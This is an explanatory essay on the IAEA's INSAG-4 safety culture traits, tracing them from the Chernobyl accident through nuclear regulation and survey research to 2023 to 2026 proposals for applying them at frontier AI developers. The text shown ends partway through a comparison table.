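# INSAG-4's "rigorous and prudent approach" and safety culture at AI developers

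## From Chernobyl to INSAG-4: the three traits as first written, 1986 to 1991

INSAG-4, published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1991 as *Safety Culture*, is a report of about thirty pages on the attitudes and working arrangements that keep nuclear power plants safe. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which wrote it, is a panel of senior experts from industry, research, education and regulation who advise the head of the IAEA. The report names three traits that everyone whose work affects reactor safety should have: a questioning attitude, a rigorous and prudent approach, and communication. The nuclear industry has used versions of that list ever since, and since 2023 it has also appeared in proposals for companies that build advanced AI.

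### Chernobyl and the first use of the term

INSAG coined the term "safety culture" in response to the Chernobyl accident in Soviet Ukraine, where the Unit 4 reactor exploded early on 26 April 1986. Soviet experts gave their account of the accident at a meeting in Vienna that August. INSAG wrote up the results the following week in the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), known as INSAG-1.

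According to that account, the reactor blew up during an electrical test. The test was meant to show whether a turbine generator, coasting to a stop with its steam cut off, could power an emergency cooling pump for 40 to 50 seconds, until diesel generators took over. Electrical specialists ran the test and thought it had no bearing on nuclear safety. The station's staff let it go ahead without formal approval from their own safety group.

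The test plan specified a reactor power of 700 to 1,000 megawatts of heat. An operator's mistake let it fall to 30. The crew could raise it only to 200, and had to pull most of the control rods out of the core to do so. The rules forbade continuous operation at that level. The crew also switched off automatic shutdown signals that might have interrupted the test. A computer printout then showed that too few rods remained in the core to guard against an emergency. INSAG judged that the operator should have shut the reactor down at that point, but the crew started the test. According to Soviet calculations, power reached 100 times its full level within four seconds of the belated order to shut down.

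INSAG-1 blamed the accident mainly on errors and "wilful violations of procedure", made far worse by a reactor design that was unstable at low power. INSAG revised this view in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), noting that in 1986 it had lacked the evidence to judge whether the procedures suited the reactor. INSAG-1 recommended better training, audits to prevent complacency, and a permanent awareness among all staff of what any departure from procedure could mean for safety. It also said that formal procedures needed proper review and approval, and had to be supplemented by a "nuclear safety culture".

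That phrase covers two failings. The operators broke standing rules, and other people had written a poor test procedure that nobody with the right knowledge had checked. Demanding obedience addresses the violations but not the poor procedure.

INSAG returned to safety culture two years later in INSAG-3, the IAEA's *Basic safety principles for nuclear power plants* (1988), and called it "crucial". INSAG-3 refers to the personal dedication and accountability of everyone whose work touches plant safety, and to "an inherently questioning attitude", which makes questioning the oldest of the three traits. *Safety principles for nuclear power plants*, a 1989 article in the IAEA's bulletin, reports more than 56 sets of comments from 25 countries. Many of them concerned safety culture. INSAG had left the meaning of the term open and had given no guidance on how to tell whether a plant had a safety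 culture, so it addressed the subject separately in INSAG-4.

### The definition and its two components

INSAG defined safety culture as the set of characteristics and attitudes, in organizations and individuals, which ensures that nuclear plant safety issues get, as an overriding priority, the attention their significance warrants. Since attitudes are hard to observe, it proposed judging them by their visible effects, such as the state of the log-books, the backlog of repairs, and what happens when somebody reports a mistake.

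INSAG-4 divides safety culture into two components. The first is the framework set by policy and management. Senior management issues a safety policy under which safety overrides production and project schedules where necessary, pays for enough experienced staff that nobody has to work in undue haste, and sets up an internal unit that scrutinizes safety practices and reports at a senior level. Managers define who is responsible for what, keep procedures clear and up to date, and train people in the consequences of mistakes as well as in the steps. The second component, which includes the three traits, is how staff at all levels respond to that framework.

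INSAG wrote all this in the present tense, as though every plant already worked this way, but explained that it was describing the circumstances it sought to promote. "Individuals adopt a rigorous and prudent approach" therefore describes what INSAG hoped people would do. INSAG also acknowledged that there was no consensus on what safety culture meant, and offered the common view of its members. It cited no study showing that plants ran more safely when their staff had these traits. In 1991, the list's only support was the judgment of experienced people who had thought hard about one terrible accident and several lesser ones.

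### The three traits

A person with a questioning attitude asks themselves eleven questions before starting any task that affects safety. Seven concern the job and the people doing it: whether they understand the task, what their responsibilities are, how those responsibilities relate to safety, whether they know enough to go ahead, what other people are responsible for, whether anything about the circumstances is unusual, and whether they need assistance. The other four concern failure: what can go wrong, what the consequences could be, what would prevent it, and what to do if a fault occurs.

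An operator about to lower a reactor's power can answer most of these questions in seconds. INSAG expected people to ask and answer them largely automatically in routine work for which they were fully trained, and more deliberately when a task had something new in it. For new and unusual tasks that were important to safety, it wanted a written procedure to settle these matters in advance. The Chernobyl test was such a task. An operator who had asked what the electrical specialists were and were not responsible for would have found that no one had thought through the test's effect on the reactor.

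The rigorous and prudent approach governs the work itself. INSAG listed eight behaviours as short phrases and did not explain them. For an operator in a control room they come to something like this:

| Behaviour | What it asks of a control-room operator |
|---|---|
| Understanding the work procedures | Know what each step does to the reactor, and why it comes where it does |
| Complying with the procedures | Carry out the steps as written and stay inside the limits on power, pressure and flow |
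| Being alert for the unexpected | Notice a reading that does not fit the plan, such as 30 megawatts where the plan has 700 |
| Stopping and thinking if a problem arises | Hold off the next step until the odd reading makes sense |
| Seeking help if necessary | Call the shift supervisor or a reactor physicist instead of guessing |
| Attending to orderliness, timeliness and housekeeping | Make checks when they fall due, keep the log current and the work area tidy |
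| Proceeding with deliberate care | Make a change, then confirm how the plant has responded before making another |
| Forgoing shortcuts | Leave the automatic shutdown signals connected, even if a shutdown would spoil the night's work |

Communication has four parts: obtaining useful information from others, passing information on, reporting and documenting the results of work "both routine and unusual", and suggesting new safety initiatives. For example, an operator coming on shift asks the outgoing crew what they have changed and tells the maintenance team which systems are out of service. The operator records uneventful tests as well as alarming ones, because people need a record of normal readings to recognize abnormal ones. If two switches are easy to confuse, the operator proposes a fix. In the appendix, INSAG also asked whether staff report errors even when they corrected them at once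 or no harm followed.

In practice, each of the three traits fails without the others, although INSAG joined them with the word "plus", which makes them look separate. Asking whether anything is unusual helps little unless the operator then stops, and stopping achieves little if they tell no one why. Someone who questions everything but has no respect for procedure will improvise, as the Chernobyl crew did for an hour. A crew that follows procedure strictly but asks no questions will carry out a bad instruction.

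### When the written step looks wrong

This last danger is related to a tension in INSAG-4 itself. INSAG-4 calls for compliance with procedures, and suggests asking whether staff follow them strictly "even when quicker methods are available". Yet it also holds that good practices are not sufficient "if applied mechanically", and that people must carry out their duties with alertness, due thought, full knowledge and sound judgement. The two demands are compatible as long as the procedure is right, because an operator can use judgement to carry it out well without departing from it for convenience. They are harder to reconcile when an operator's own thinking leads to the conclusion that the procedure is mistaken.

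INSAG put that case in the appendix, among twenty questions on the attitudes of individuals. It asked what an operator or a maintenance worker would do if, partway through a written procedure, they came upon a step they thought was a mistake. The next question puts the same case to an instructor. INSAG answered neither question. It meant the appendix to provoke thought within each organization and did not want a checklist.

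The trait lists rule out two answers. Carrying out the step just because it is in the procedure is the mechanical practice that INSAG rejected. Quietly doing what the procedure's author presumably meant breaks the rule on compliance and leaves the error in place for the next shift. In the slower answer that remains, the operator stops before the step, keeps the plant in a condition they know to be safe, and works out what the step would do. They tell the supervisor and wait until someone with the authority confirms or changes the step. Then they record what happened and ask for the procedure to be corrected.

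The IAEA took much the same position three years later in its *ASCOT Guidelines* (1994), which turned the appendix into a manual for visiting review teams (ASCOT stands for Assessment of Safety Culture in Organizations Team). Reviewers were to ask staff how often they had found a mistake in a procedure and what they did about it. They were then to look for records of procedures changed because of staff input, a documented policy on reporting such errors, and exercises in which staff walk through a procedure to check it. If a worker discovered an error halfway through a task, reviewers hoped to see an honest admission and no fear of unwarranted reprisals. The guidelines ruled out "unpermitted deviations", which leaves room for authorized ones.

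The Chernobyl test plan called for the operators to start a fourth coolant pump in each of the reactor's two loops, on the assumption that the reactor would be running at 700 megawatts or more. According to INSAG-1, they did so at 200 megawatts, where the water met so little resistance that the pumps exceeded their permitted flow and the reactor became harder to control. No one could have found the mistake by reading the plan alone, because the step was wrong only for the reactor's actual conditions. To catch it, an operator had to understand what the step was for and notice that conditions had changed. They also had to be willing to hold up the test, and INSAG's impression was that those present had come to regard it as essential.

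### Two limits of the text

INSAG worded the traits for operating staff because it considered those staff the most directly responsible. It added that the points apply "in different ways" to everyone with duties important to nuclear safety, but did not explain how. Designers and researchers therefore have to work out how the traits apply to their own jobs. "Complying with the procedures", for example, gives much less guidance to someone whose job is to try what nobody has tried before than to someone at a control desk.

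The other limit is that INSAG asked people to stop and think but did not grant them stop-work authority, a worker's recognized right to halt a task on safety grounds without first getting permission. Operators can pause their own work, but they may not be able to hold up a test that their superiors want finished. INSAG-4 leans towards the superiors, since it calls for strong lines of authority and gives delegated responsibility for the plant's safety to the plant manager. The closest it comes to stop-work authority is two questions in the appendix, about what staff would do if they saw actions that might reduce safety margins and whether junior staff have a known way to take a safety concern directly to the plant manager. A route for complaints is useful, but it takes days, which would have been too slow for the Chernobyl crew because they had only minutes to act.

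### What INSAG asked of managers

Unless operators have the right to halt work, what happens to one who does depends on the boss's reaction. INSAG recognized this and held that individuals' attitudes depend mainly on the practices that shape their working environment, and that managers are responsible for those practices.

INSAG-4 advises managers to praise particularly good safety attitudes and try to reward them tangibly. At operating plants, they should not base incentives on production alone or reward high output that comes at the expense of safety. They should treat errors mainly as something to learn from, and encourage people to find, report and correct faults in their own work. They should discipline repeated deficiency or gross negligence, but never in a way that would "encourage the concealment of errors". INSAG called this "a delicate balance" and offered no rule for striking it.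 A worker deciding whether to report a mistake has to guess whether the boss will see it as an honest slip or as negligence, and one harsh punishment may be enough to stop the whole shift from reporting mistakes.

The appendix includes questions that test whether managers are serious about safety. When a safety concern delays a plant's start-up, do managers use the occasion to show that safety comes first? When the workload is heavy, do they remind staff that haste and shortcuts are inappropriate? Can anyone name a case in which a person's attitude to safety decided a promotion? These questions are better than most in the document because a manager cannot answer them by pointing to a policy statement.

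### What INSAG asked of research organizations

INSAG-4 also states, much more briefly, what it expects of organizations that support a plant from outside, including those responsible for design, manufacture and research. Their main duty is the quality of what they deliver, whether a component, software or a safety report. This is the part of INSAG-4 most directly relevant to companies that build advanced AI, which are more like laboratories than power stations in that they spend much of their effort designing, training and testing new systems.

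INSAG-4 says that research organizations monitor work around the world that might affect the conclusions of a safety analysis, and promptly report it to the people accountable for safety. Their researchers stay alert for misinterpretation or misuse of their results. The appendix adds eight questions, including whether researchers understand how others will use their findings in safety analyses, know how others extrapolate their data beyond the range of the experiments, state the limitations of their results, and report misuse when they see it. It also asks whether there is a mechanism for reporting new information that may invalidate an earlier safety analysis, and "What is the appeal route if the first level of notification is ineffective?" That last question covers the possibility that someone gives a warning and nobody acts on it, which the four points on communication leave out.

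The IAEA's 1994 manual for reviewers, the *ASCOT Guidelines*, described a problem peculiar to research organizations: they are remote from the everyday operation of the plant. It observed that many of them work on nuclear applications only occasionally, and that their staff may not be up to date on the equipment's operating limits. It suggested that reviewers ask how often researchers visit a plant.

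All of this assumes that any harm will occur at the plant, where an operator relies on a number the researcher produced. INSAG had little to say to researchers whose own experiments are hazardous, as an AI developer's tests of a powerful model can be. The relevant advice is in the part on operating plants, where INSAG asked for particular care with special activities such as tests. It also required that any with safety implications undergo a "systematic independent examination", which the turbine test at Chernobyl never had.

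## What the nuclear industry made of the traits, 1992 to 2026

When INSAG published the three traits in 1991, it still believed that the Chernobyl operators had broken several rules. It revised that view after two Soviet commissions re-examined the accident. Its new account, INSAG-7, which the IAEA published in November 1992, put more of the blame on the reactor's design and on poor procedures.

### Chernobyl reconsidered

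Several of the violations that INSAG had listed in 1986 turned out not to be violations at all.

| What INSAG believed in 1986 | What it concluded in 1992 |
|---|---|
| The rules forbade sustained operation below 700 megawatts | No such rule existed, though one should have |
| An operator's error let the power fall to 30 megawatts | The cause is unknown, and the control system may have been at fault |
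| The crew broke the rules by disabling the emergency cooling system | The chief engineer had approved this, and it did not affect the accident |
| The crew blocked an automatic shutdown that would have saved the reactor | Procedures required the block at low power, and the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor slightly sooner |
| The crew left too few control rods in the core | They did, but they probably did not know how few, or how dangerous this was |

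The computer that calculated the rod margin was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure. Operators thought the margin mattered for keeping power even across the core. They did not know that a low margin also made the reactor prone to runaway surges.

The shutdown system had a worse flaw. Each control rod carried a length of graphite beneath the part that absorbs neutrons. When the rod was fully raised, 1.25 metres of water lay below the graphite. As the rod began to descend, the graphite pushed that water out and briefly increased the reaction at the bottom of the core. INSAG judged that this effect was probably decisive, so the order to shut down may have been what finally destroyed the reactor. Engineers had discovered the problem at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983. The chief design engineer told the other plants about it and promised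 changes, but did not make them.

Anatoly Dyatlov, Chernobyl's former deputy chief engineer for operations, thought INSAG had still not gone far enough. In Nuclear Engineering International, he disputed its account of how water boiled in the core, an error he had pointed out to the head of the IAEA in 1987.

This weakens any lesson that depends on following procedures. A crew that followed all of the plant's normal rules could still have run the reactor at 200 megawatts. A procedure protects people only from the hazards that the people who wrote it understood, and at Chernobyl those who knew about the rod flaw had not put it in the operating instructions.

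INSAG still faulted the crew, finding that when they could not reach the planned power, they "did not stop and think" but changed the test on the spot. It added that when a test procedure proves defective or unworkable, the test should stop while people evaluate any change through a process planned in advance. This comes close to answering the question INSAG had left open a year earlier, of what a worker should do when a step looks wrong. The revision left a stronger case for stopping to think than for compliance, both of which are part of the rigorous and prudent approach.

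### How to inspect a culture

Soon after INSAG-4 appeared, people began asking the IAEA whether anyone could assess an organization's safety culture. The IAEA tried to do so with its ASCOT reviews. Under its 1994 guidelines, three experts would spend a week in the host country, starting with the regulator, then visiting the company's headquarters, and spending most of their time at the plant. There they would look for leaks, bad lighting and rubbish, read the records, and then interview staff using open-ended questions.

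The IAEA warned that much of what the reviewers were looking for lay "below the surface", where no check on equipment or paperwork would find it. It also ruled out scores and comparisons between plants, because it wanted reviews to identify improvements. That probably made hosts more willing to be frank, but it also meant the reviews produced no figures for testing whether plants with better cultures were safer.

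INSAG gave more practical advice in the IAEA's *Key Practical Issues in Strengthening Safety Culture* (INSAG-15, 2002). It described organizations as passing through three stages. They first treat safety as a matter of obeying outside rules, then set their own safety goals, and eventually have most of their staff actively improving safety. INSAG thought most nuclear organizations had reached the second stage and fewer had reached the third. It did not want any to skip the first, because it regarded a culture of compliance and good engineering as prerequisites for the later stages.

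But INSAG also considered why people stop complying. Workers who see no point in a procedure find ways around it, and INSAG feared that this habit would spread from minor requirements to vital ones. It therefore advised managers to write procedures with the people who use them, explain the reasons, and concentrate on the main risks.

### Davis-Besse

By then the American industry had had a serious failure of its own. On 6 March 2002, staff at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a football-sized cavity in the reactor vessel head, the heavy steel lid of the pressure vessel. Operators dissolve boric acid in the cooling water to help control the reaction. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), boric acid had leaked through cracks around the openings for the control rod drives and eaten into the steel.

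The plant itself named its safety culture as a root cause, and listed four weaknesses:

- too little focus on nuclear safety
- poor analysis of what problems meant for safety
- repairs that dealt with symptoms instead of causes
- failure to apply experience from elsewhere to its own plant

These roughly correspond to the questions INSAG wanted people to ask, and none of them is a broken rule. Someone can do the useful job of cleaning acid off a reactor head without asking where the acid came from or what it could do to the steel. Asking what had happened at other plants would have been part of the third trait, communication.

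INSAG-15, published six months later, includes a table that divides the decline of safety into five stages: overconfidence, complacency, denial, danger and collapse. In the denial stage, staff treat a growing number of events as isolated cases, do not look properly for root causes and leave corrective work unfinished. The plant's diagnosis of itself was similar. INSAG wanted organizations to recognize the decline no later than early in the denial stage, but people in denial are badly placed to recognize it.

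The Union of Concerned Scientists (2017), an American advocacy group, named Davis-Besse among several plants that had severe safety problems because workers who spoke up were ignored or even punished. If that is right, training individuals to ask more questions would not have been enough. The group also criticized the NRC's culture.

### The American and British models

The NRC had been interested in safety culture since 1989. The NRC's *Safety Culture Common Language* (2014) recounts that each step it took followed trouble at a plant. The agency issued its first policy statement after an incident at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, and a second in 1996 after retaliation against whistleblowers at Millstone in Connecticut. It changed its inspections after Davis-Besse. Since 2006, inspectors have been able to link a fault at a plant to an underlying weakness in areas such as staff performance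 or the handling of problems, and the NRC has been able to assess the safety culture of a plant that performs badly enough.

In 2011 the NRC issued a broader policy statement with nine traits, set out in *Traits of a Positive Safety Culture*. They include leadership, personal accountability, work processes, a questioning attitude, and an environment in which people can raise concerns without retaliation. Regulators, industry representatives and members of the public then held four workshops to agree on shared terms. They added a tenth trait, decision-making, and divided the ten into 40 attributes with examples of each. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the US industry's body, published the same list.

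INSAG-4's questioning attitude and communication both survive as named traits in the American list. The rigorous and prudent approach does not, although most of its contents do:

- Following procedures is now part of work processes.
- Stopping in the face of the unexpected is part of the questioning attitude.
- Prudence is part of decision-making, where staff must establish that an action is safe before they proceed, and do not need to prove it unsafe in order to stop.

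The rule on prudence is more exact than anything in INSAG-4. It requires the person who wants to continue to produce the evidence, whereas in many safety disputes the person who wants to stop must provide it.

Lochbaum (2014), in *NRC and Safety Culture*, mocked the 2011 statement for declaring a positive safety culture important without requiring plant owners to have one. That description is fair. The NRC can reply that its inspectors look for signs of a weak culture, and INSAG had conceded in 2002 that nobody can regulate safety culture directly. But inspectors mostly see a weak culture after it has produced faults they can write up.

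Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation uses a shorter model. Its *Safety Culture: Definition and Model* (2025) lists six dimensions: senior leadership, line management, immersion (whether staff feel valued and engaged), accountability, challenge and reporting. These contain 15 attributes. The model came out of research to develop a staff survey, in which all of Britain's nuclear site licensees took part.

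One attribute is "informed compliance", which means that people follow the rules and understand why they matter, "rather than blindly carrying out safety procedures that are poorly understood". The regulator lists two opposite signs of an unhealthy culture: staff often bypass simple rules, or they carry out procedures whether or not they understand them. Requiring understanding as well as compliance is sensible after INSAG-7, because a worker who knows what a rule is for has some chance of noticing when it no longer serves that purpose. The regulator expects workers to stop and ask why whenever something feels unsafe.

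### Turning "stop and think" into a routine

Telling people to stop and think does little for someone who is confident but wrong, because they see no reason to stop. The industry's solution was to make pausing a habit for people whether or not they feel doubt. INSAG-15 recommends that every individual or team stop and review safety before starting a piece of work, and mentions the STAR technique ("stop, think, act, review").

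Suppose a technician has to open one valve in a row of identical ones. They stop with a hand near the valve and read the label. They check that it matches the procedure, think about what should happen when the valve opens, and decide what to do if something else happens. Then they open it and confirm that the pressure has changed as expected. This takes a few seconds. INSAG wanted people to assume while doing this that the worst could happen, and to seek advice if they did not understand the situation.

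Idaho National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy site, includes STAR in a 2021 pocket guide for staff. The guide arranges such tools in the order of a job. Before the work, staff hold a briefing and use a tool called "Take a Minute". During the work, they check themselves with STAR, check each other, follow rules on using procedures and on communicating, and use a tool called "Stop When Unsure". Afterward, they review the job.

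A technician can use STAR without anyone noticing, but "Stop When Unsure" requires some form of stop-work authority, because stopping a job over a doubt delays work and may annoy a supervisor. INSAG-4 had not provided this authority. INSAG-15 went part of the way by asking managers to praise employees who stop work over a reasonable doubt, and to back them even if production suffers. But praise depends on the manager, and it comes after the worker has taken the risk.

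The NRC list of 2014 is firmer. Under it, staff stop when a procedure is unclear or they cannot perform it as written, and they wait until someone resolves the problem. Licensed operators on shift have "the authority and responsibility" to put the plant in a safe condition when they face unexpected or uncertain conditions. A Chernobyl operator would have needed this power, and operators can use it without asking permission. The list is less explicit about other workers, who are to stop their own tasks with their leaders' support but are given no formal right to halt someone else's work. It is also a reference document and does not bind plants as a regulation would.

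### Do plants with better cultures perform better?

For two decades the industry promoted these traits without much evidence that they worked. According to an early research survey published by the NRC, evidence linking culture to safety was easier to find for chemical plants than for nuclear ones.

For *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (2014), Morrow, Koves and Barnes invited 6,333 randomly chosen workers to take an online survey in the summer of 2010. Two of the researchers worked for the NRC and the third for INPO. They got 2,876 usable responses from 63 sites, 97% of those operating in the United States. Workers rated statements such as "nuclear safety takes priority over production goals" on a seven-point scale. The researchers kept 60 statements, which fell into nine groups, including management commitment, questioning attitude and training quality.

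They then compared each site's average score with 11 measures of its performance in 2010 and again in 2011. A correlation of −1 would mean that a measure of trouble fell in perfect step as the culture score rose, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. These are some of the results for the overall score:

| Measure of trouble at the plant | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
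| Inspection findings about identifying and fixing problems | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36 | −0.22* |
| Safety allegations made to the NRC | −0.21* | −0.36 |
| Production lost to unplanned events | −0.11* | −0.31 |
| Staff injury accidents | 0.01* | −0.25* |

\* Not statistically significant.

Plants with better scores generally had less trouble. The significant correlations are moderate, corresponding to 7% to 21% of the variation between plants. Morrow and colleagues compared ten culture scores with 22 performance figures, so chance alone would make about 11 of the 220 results look significant. Far more than 11 were significant, but the culture scores overlap heavily, so many of these results repeat one another.

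These findings do not show that a good culture prevents trouble. The researchers surveyed each plant only once and said they could not establish cause. Workers at a plant that has just had two emergency shutdowns may think less of its culture because of them. A third factor, such as a well-funded owner, could improve both the equipment and morale. The 2011 figures are a somewhat better test because they come after the survey, but a plant that struggles one year often struggles the next. The figures also cover only minor trouble, and serious nuclear accidents are too rare for a study like this to test directly whether culture prevents them.

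The results for individual traits are suggestive. Questioning attitude had some of the strongest correlations, including −0.41 and −0.48 with allegations to the NRC in the two years. Morrow and colleagues suggested that workers take concerns to the regulator when they have lost confidence in how their plant handles them. However, the sample statement for questioning attitude is about whether staff promptly identify and report conditions that affect safety, so the score reflects reporting as well as questioning. The survey had no group of statements called "rigorous and prudent approach". The nearest was decision-making, which included a statement about taking a conservative approach to safety. It also correlated with many of the measures.

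### Objections and replies

Critics complain that safety culture is too vague to measure. The definitions do differ. INSAG wrote of characteristics and attitudes, the NRC writes of values and behaviours, and the British regulator begins with unconscious assumptions. The concept is also easy to apply in hindsight. The National Academies' *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) found that the lack of a strong safety culture contributed to the accident, and investigators have reached similar conclusions about oil rigs, refineries and mines. These conclusions may well be right, but commissions do not investigate plants that have a poor culture and have not had an accident.

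Surveys partly address this, because they cover plants with and without trouble. Morrow and colleagues found enough agreement among workers at the same site to treat the overall score as a property of the plant, but they could not offer a threshold between a healthy culture and an unhealthy one. INSAG had warned in 2002 that indicators of culture are hard to measure reliably and should not be given undue weight.

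Another complaint is that talk of attitudes lets designers and managers blame the workforce. The Soviet account of Chernobyl in 1986 is the obvious example. INSAG replied in 1992 that safety culture had been deficient among the reactor's designers, builders and regulators "to no lesser extent" than among its operators.

The American survey also gives little support for putting the burden on individuals. Most of the workers strongly agreed with statements about their personal responsibility for safety, with an average of 6.54 out of 7, but those answers had little connection with how their plants performed. Their opinion of management's commitment was much more closely connected with performance. A company will therefore learn more about its culture by asking staff about management than by asking them about themselves.

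The objection that compliance crowds out judgement is harder to answer. "Informed compliance" and the rule about stopping when a procedure does not work are both meant to leave room for judgement. But procedures are much easier to audit than judgement, and each incident gives an organization a reason to add another procedure. In Britain this has become a political dispute. The government set up the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce in 2025, and that November it concluded that the nuclear sector had become too averse to risk and too attached to process.

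INSAG's original definition offers some protection against this. It called for safety issues to get the attention "warranted by their significance", which implies that minor issues warrant less. The current American and British definitions emphasize safety over competing goals and don't mention proportion, although the NRC includes it in its trait on finding and fixing problems. An organization could meet the newer definitions by treating every safety issue as equally grave. Its staff would then give much of their attention to paperwork and have less left for a reading of 30 megawatts when the planned level is 700.

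## Proposals to bring the traits into AI companies, 2023 to mid-2026

In 2023, researchers concerned about severe AI accidents began urging frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, to adopt the nuclear industry's idea of safety culture. Their proposals included the questioning attitude by name and communication in substance, but only parts of the rigorous and prudent approach, under other names.

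### Who borrowed what

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) recommended a questioning attitude, in which people continually challenge current conditions and activities to find discrepancies that might lead to errors. Hendrycks and his coauthors thought this attitude might have prevented the Chernobyl explosion. It could plausibly have led the crew to challenge the badly planned test, but it was less likely to have revealed the flaw in the control rods, which nobody had explained to them.

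Hendrycks and colleagues give less space to communication, listing the ability to discuss risks without fear of retribution as one mark of a strong safety culture. They also add a "security mindset" from computer security, which means thinking like an attacker and planning for the worst case. INSAG's eleven questions cover faults and mistakes, but not an opponent trying to cause them.

They illustrated a weak culture with an invented story. A company's chief risk officer warns that the latest model is worryingly good at hacking. The other executives reply that competitors do even less about safety, and the officer reluctantly signs off. When this happens again, the officer resigns, but a non-disparagement agreement prevents the officer from speaking out. The officer asks the right questions and tells the right people, but has no power to stop the work.

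In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers prove to a regulator that their work keeps certain risks below set limits, such as a 1 in 100,000 chance of widespread loss of control over AI systems. Most of the proof would be technical, but some would concern how the company works, including its safety culture. Their model was the IAEA's reviews of nuclear plants. A developer could present its own evidence or obtain a high enough score from independent assessors.

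Adding a pass mark to the IAEA's method is odd, since the agency's 1994 guidelines ruled out scores. A company that needs to pass before it can release a product has good reason to coach its staff for the interviews. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) also cites the IAEA's visits when it discusses audits of developers' safety culture, and treats such audits as a possible part of an international treaty.

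The most detailed plan, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026), proposed that outside experts with access to confidential information check developers' safety claims. These auditors would examine a company's models and systems, its computing hardware and its governance, including its culture. If staff interviews showed, for example, that people in one department habitually cut corners, the auditors would have reason to trust that department's paperwork less.

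Brundage and colleagues described four levels of audit. At the lowest, auditors spend a few weeks on one system, interview key staff and largely rely on what the company tells them. At the second, they spend months and ask people in several departments how decisions are made in practice, then compare the answers with the policy. Only at the third level do auditors fully assess safety culture, as part of a multiyear engagement that could cost several million dollars a year. Brundage and colleagues thought third-level audits might become feasible in early 2027 if companies and funders invested heavily. They found that, as of December 2025, outside assessments of AI companies rarely covered safety culture.

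The IAEA's review took three people a week. An AI audit at the third level takes more people and time, largely because it covers far more than culture. The IAEA's method doesn't require a developer to wait for the rest of such an audit, so a small team could interview staff now.

### What developers have promised

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers sign, already calls for a "healthy risk culture" in Measure 8.3. Independent experts drafted the code, published in July 2025. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists some of the code's examples: leaders set the tone, staff have incentives and enough independence to discourage excessive risk-taking and to assess risks without bias, and people use the internal reporting channels and get an appropriate response. Whether people use a channel is a better test than whether it exists, though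 a lack of reports can mean either that nothing is wrong or that nobody trusts the channel.

The code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list. Companies may prove in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, but the Commission's *General FAQ* explains that enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they follow the code. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), enforcement was to start on 2 August 2026. The prospect of enforcement gives the measure more force than the NRC's 2011 policy statement, which required nothing of plant owners, although officials will still find it hard to prove that a culture is unhealthy.

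Most other commitments are in frontier safety frameworks, in which developers explain which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation group METR, companies began publishing these in September 2023, and sixteen promised to do so at a summit in Seoul the following May. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which gives companies some reason to keep their promises but also a reason to word them loosely.

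*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%.

Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on risk culture. NVIDIA scored highest, at 75%, for making risk awareness part of its engineers' daily work, interviewing them about early warning signs and holding regular safety drills. Anthropic and xAI each scored 50% on weaker grounds. Anthropic requires periodic training in information security, and xAI may survey its employees about where AI is heading.

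Some companies did much better on channels for speaking up. Anthropic and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90%, and Microsoft and xAI scored 75%, but most of the others scored 10% or less. Anthropic's staff can anonymously report violations to the officer responsible for the policy. The company promised to protect them from retaliation and to give them a way to reach the board if the report is about that officer. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to keep people from raising safety concerns in public, a promise that would have helped the risk officer in the story.

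Some of the gap may arise because a reporting channel is easier to put in a policy than a habit. Stelling and colleagues scored documents and warned that actual practice may be better or worse. A company whose engineers double-check everything gets no credit for the habit if its framework does not mention it.

### The eight behaviours at an AI developer

No proposal for AI companies appears to use the phrase "rigorous and prudent approach", though a few call for rigour. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) calls for extreme rigour in research, and likens its proposed norms to those of organizations that run hazardous operations with very few accidents. The EU code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), defines "high scientific and technical rigour" as a standard for tests of models. The results must be accurate and reproducible, and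 must indicate how the model behaves outside the test. In INSAG-4, rigour instead describes how a person works. An evaluator could produce a reproducible result and still ignore an odd reading that the test was not designed to measure.

Wasil and colleagues would place the burden of proof on developers. This requirement parallels INSAG-4's prudence and extends the NRC's rule for plant staff to a whole company.

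The table pairs each of INSAG's eight behaviours with its nearest counterpart at a frontier developer. The pairings are an interpretation, since neither INSAG nor Stelling and colleagues made them. The last column draws on Stelling and colleagues' scores and descriptions.

| INSAG's behaviour | Nearest counterpart at a developer | In the twelve frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the work procedures | Staff know what a safety test is meant to detect and what could spoil the result | Little; NVIDIA's work with its engineers comes closest |
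| Complying with the procedures | Staff follow the test protocol and release a model only after it passes a defined decision point, or release gate | Yes; ten score 50% or more on rules for such decisions |
| Being alert for the unexpected | Staff look for dangers that no existing test covers | Hardly; most score near zero on finding unknown risks |
| Stopping and thinking if a problem arises | Someone pauses a training run or holds back a model | Partly; eight score 25% or less |
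| Seeking help if necessary | Staff take a worrying result to a safety committee or outside experts | Uneven; OpenAI has a strong advisory group, but five companies score 10% or less on escalation |
| Attending to orderliness, timeliness and housekeeping | Staff repeat tests on schedule and keep full records | Anthropic and Naver set intervals for testing; seven score 10% or less |
| Proceeding with deliberate care | Staff change one thing, test the model again, then continue | Partly; Amazon and Microsoft promise to retest models with safeguards in place |
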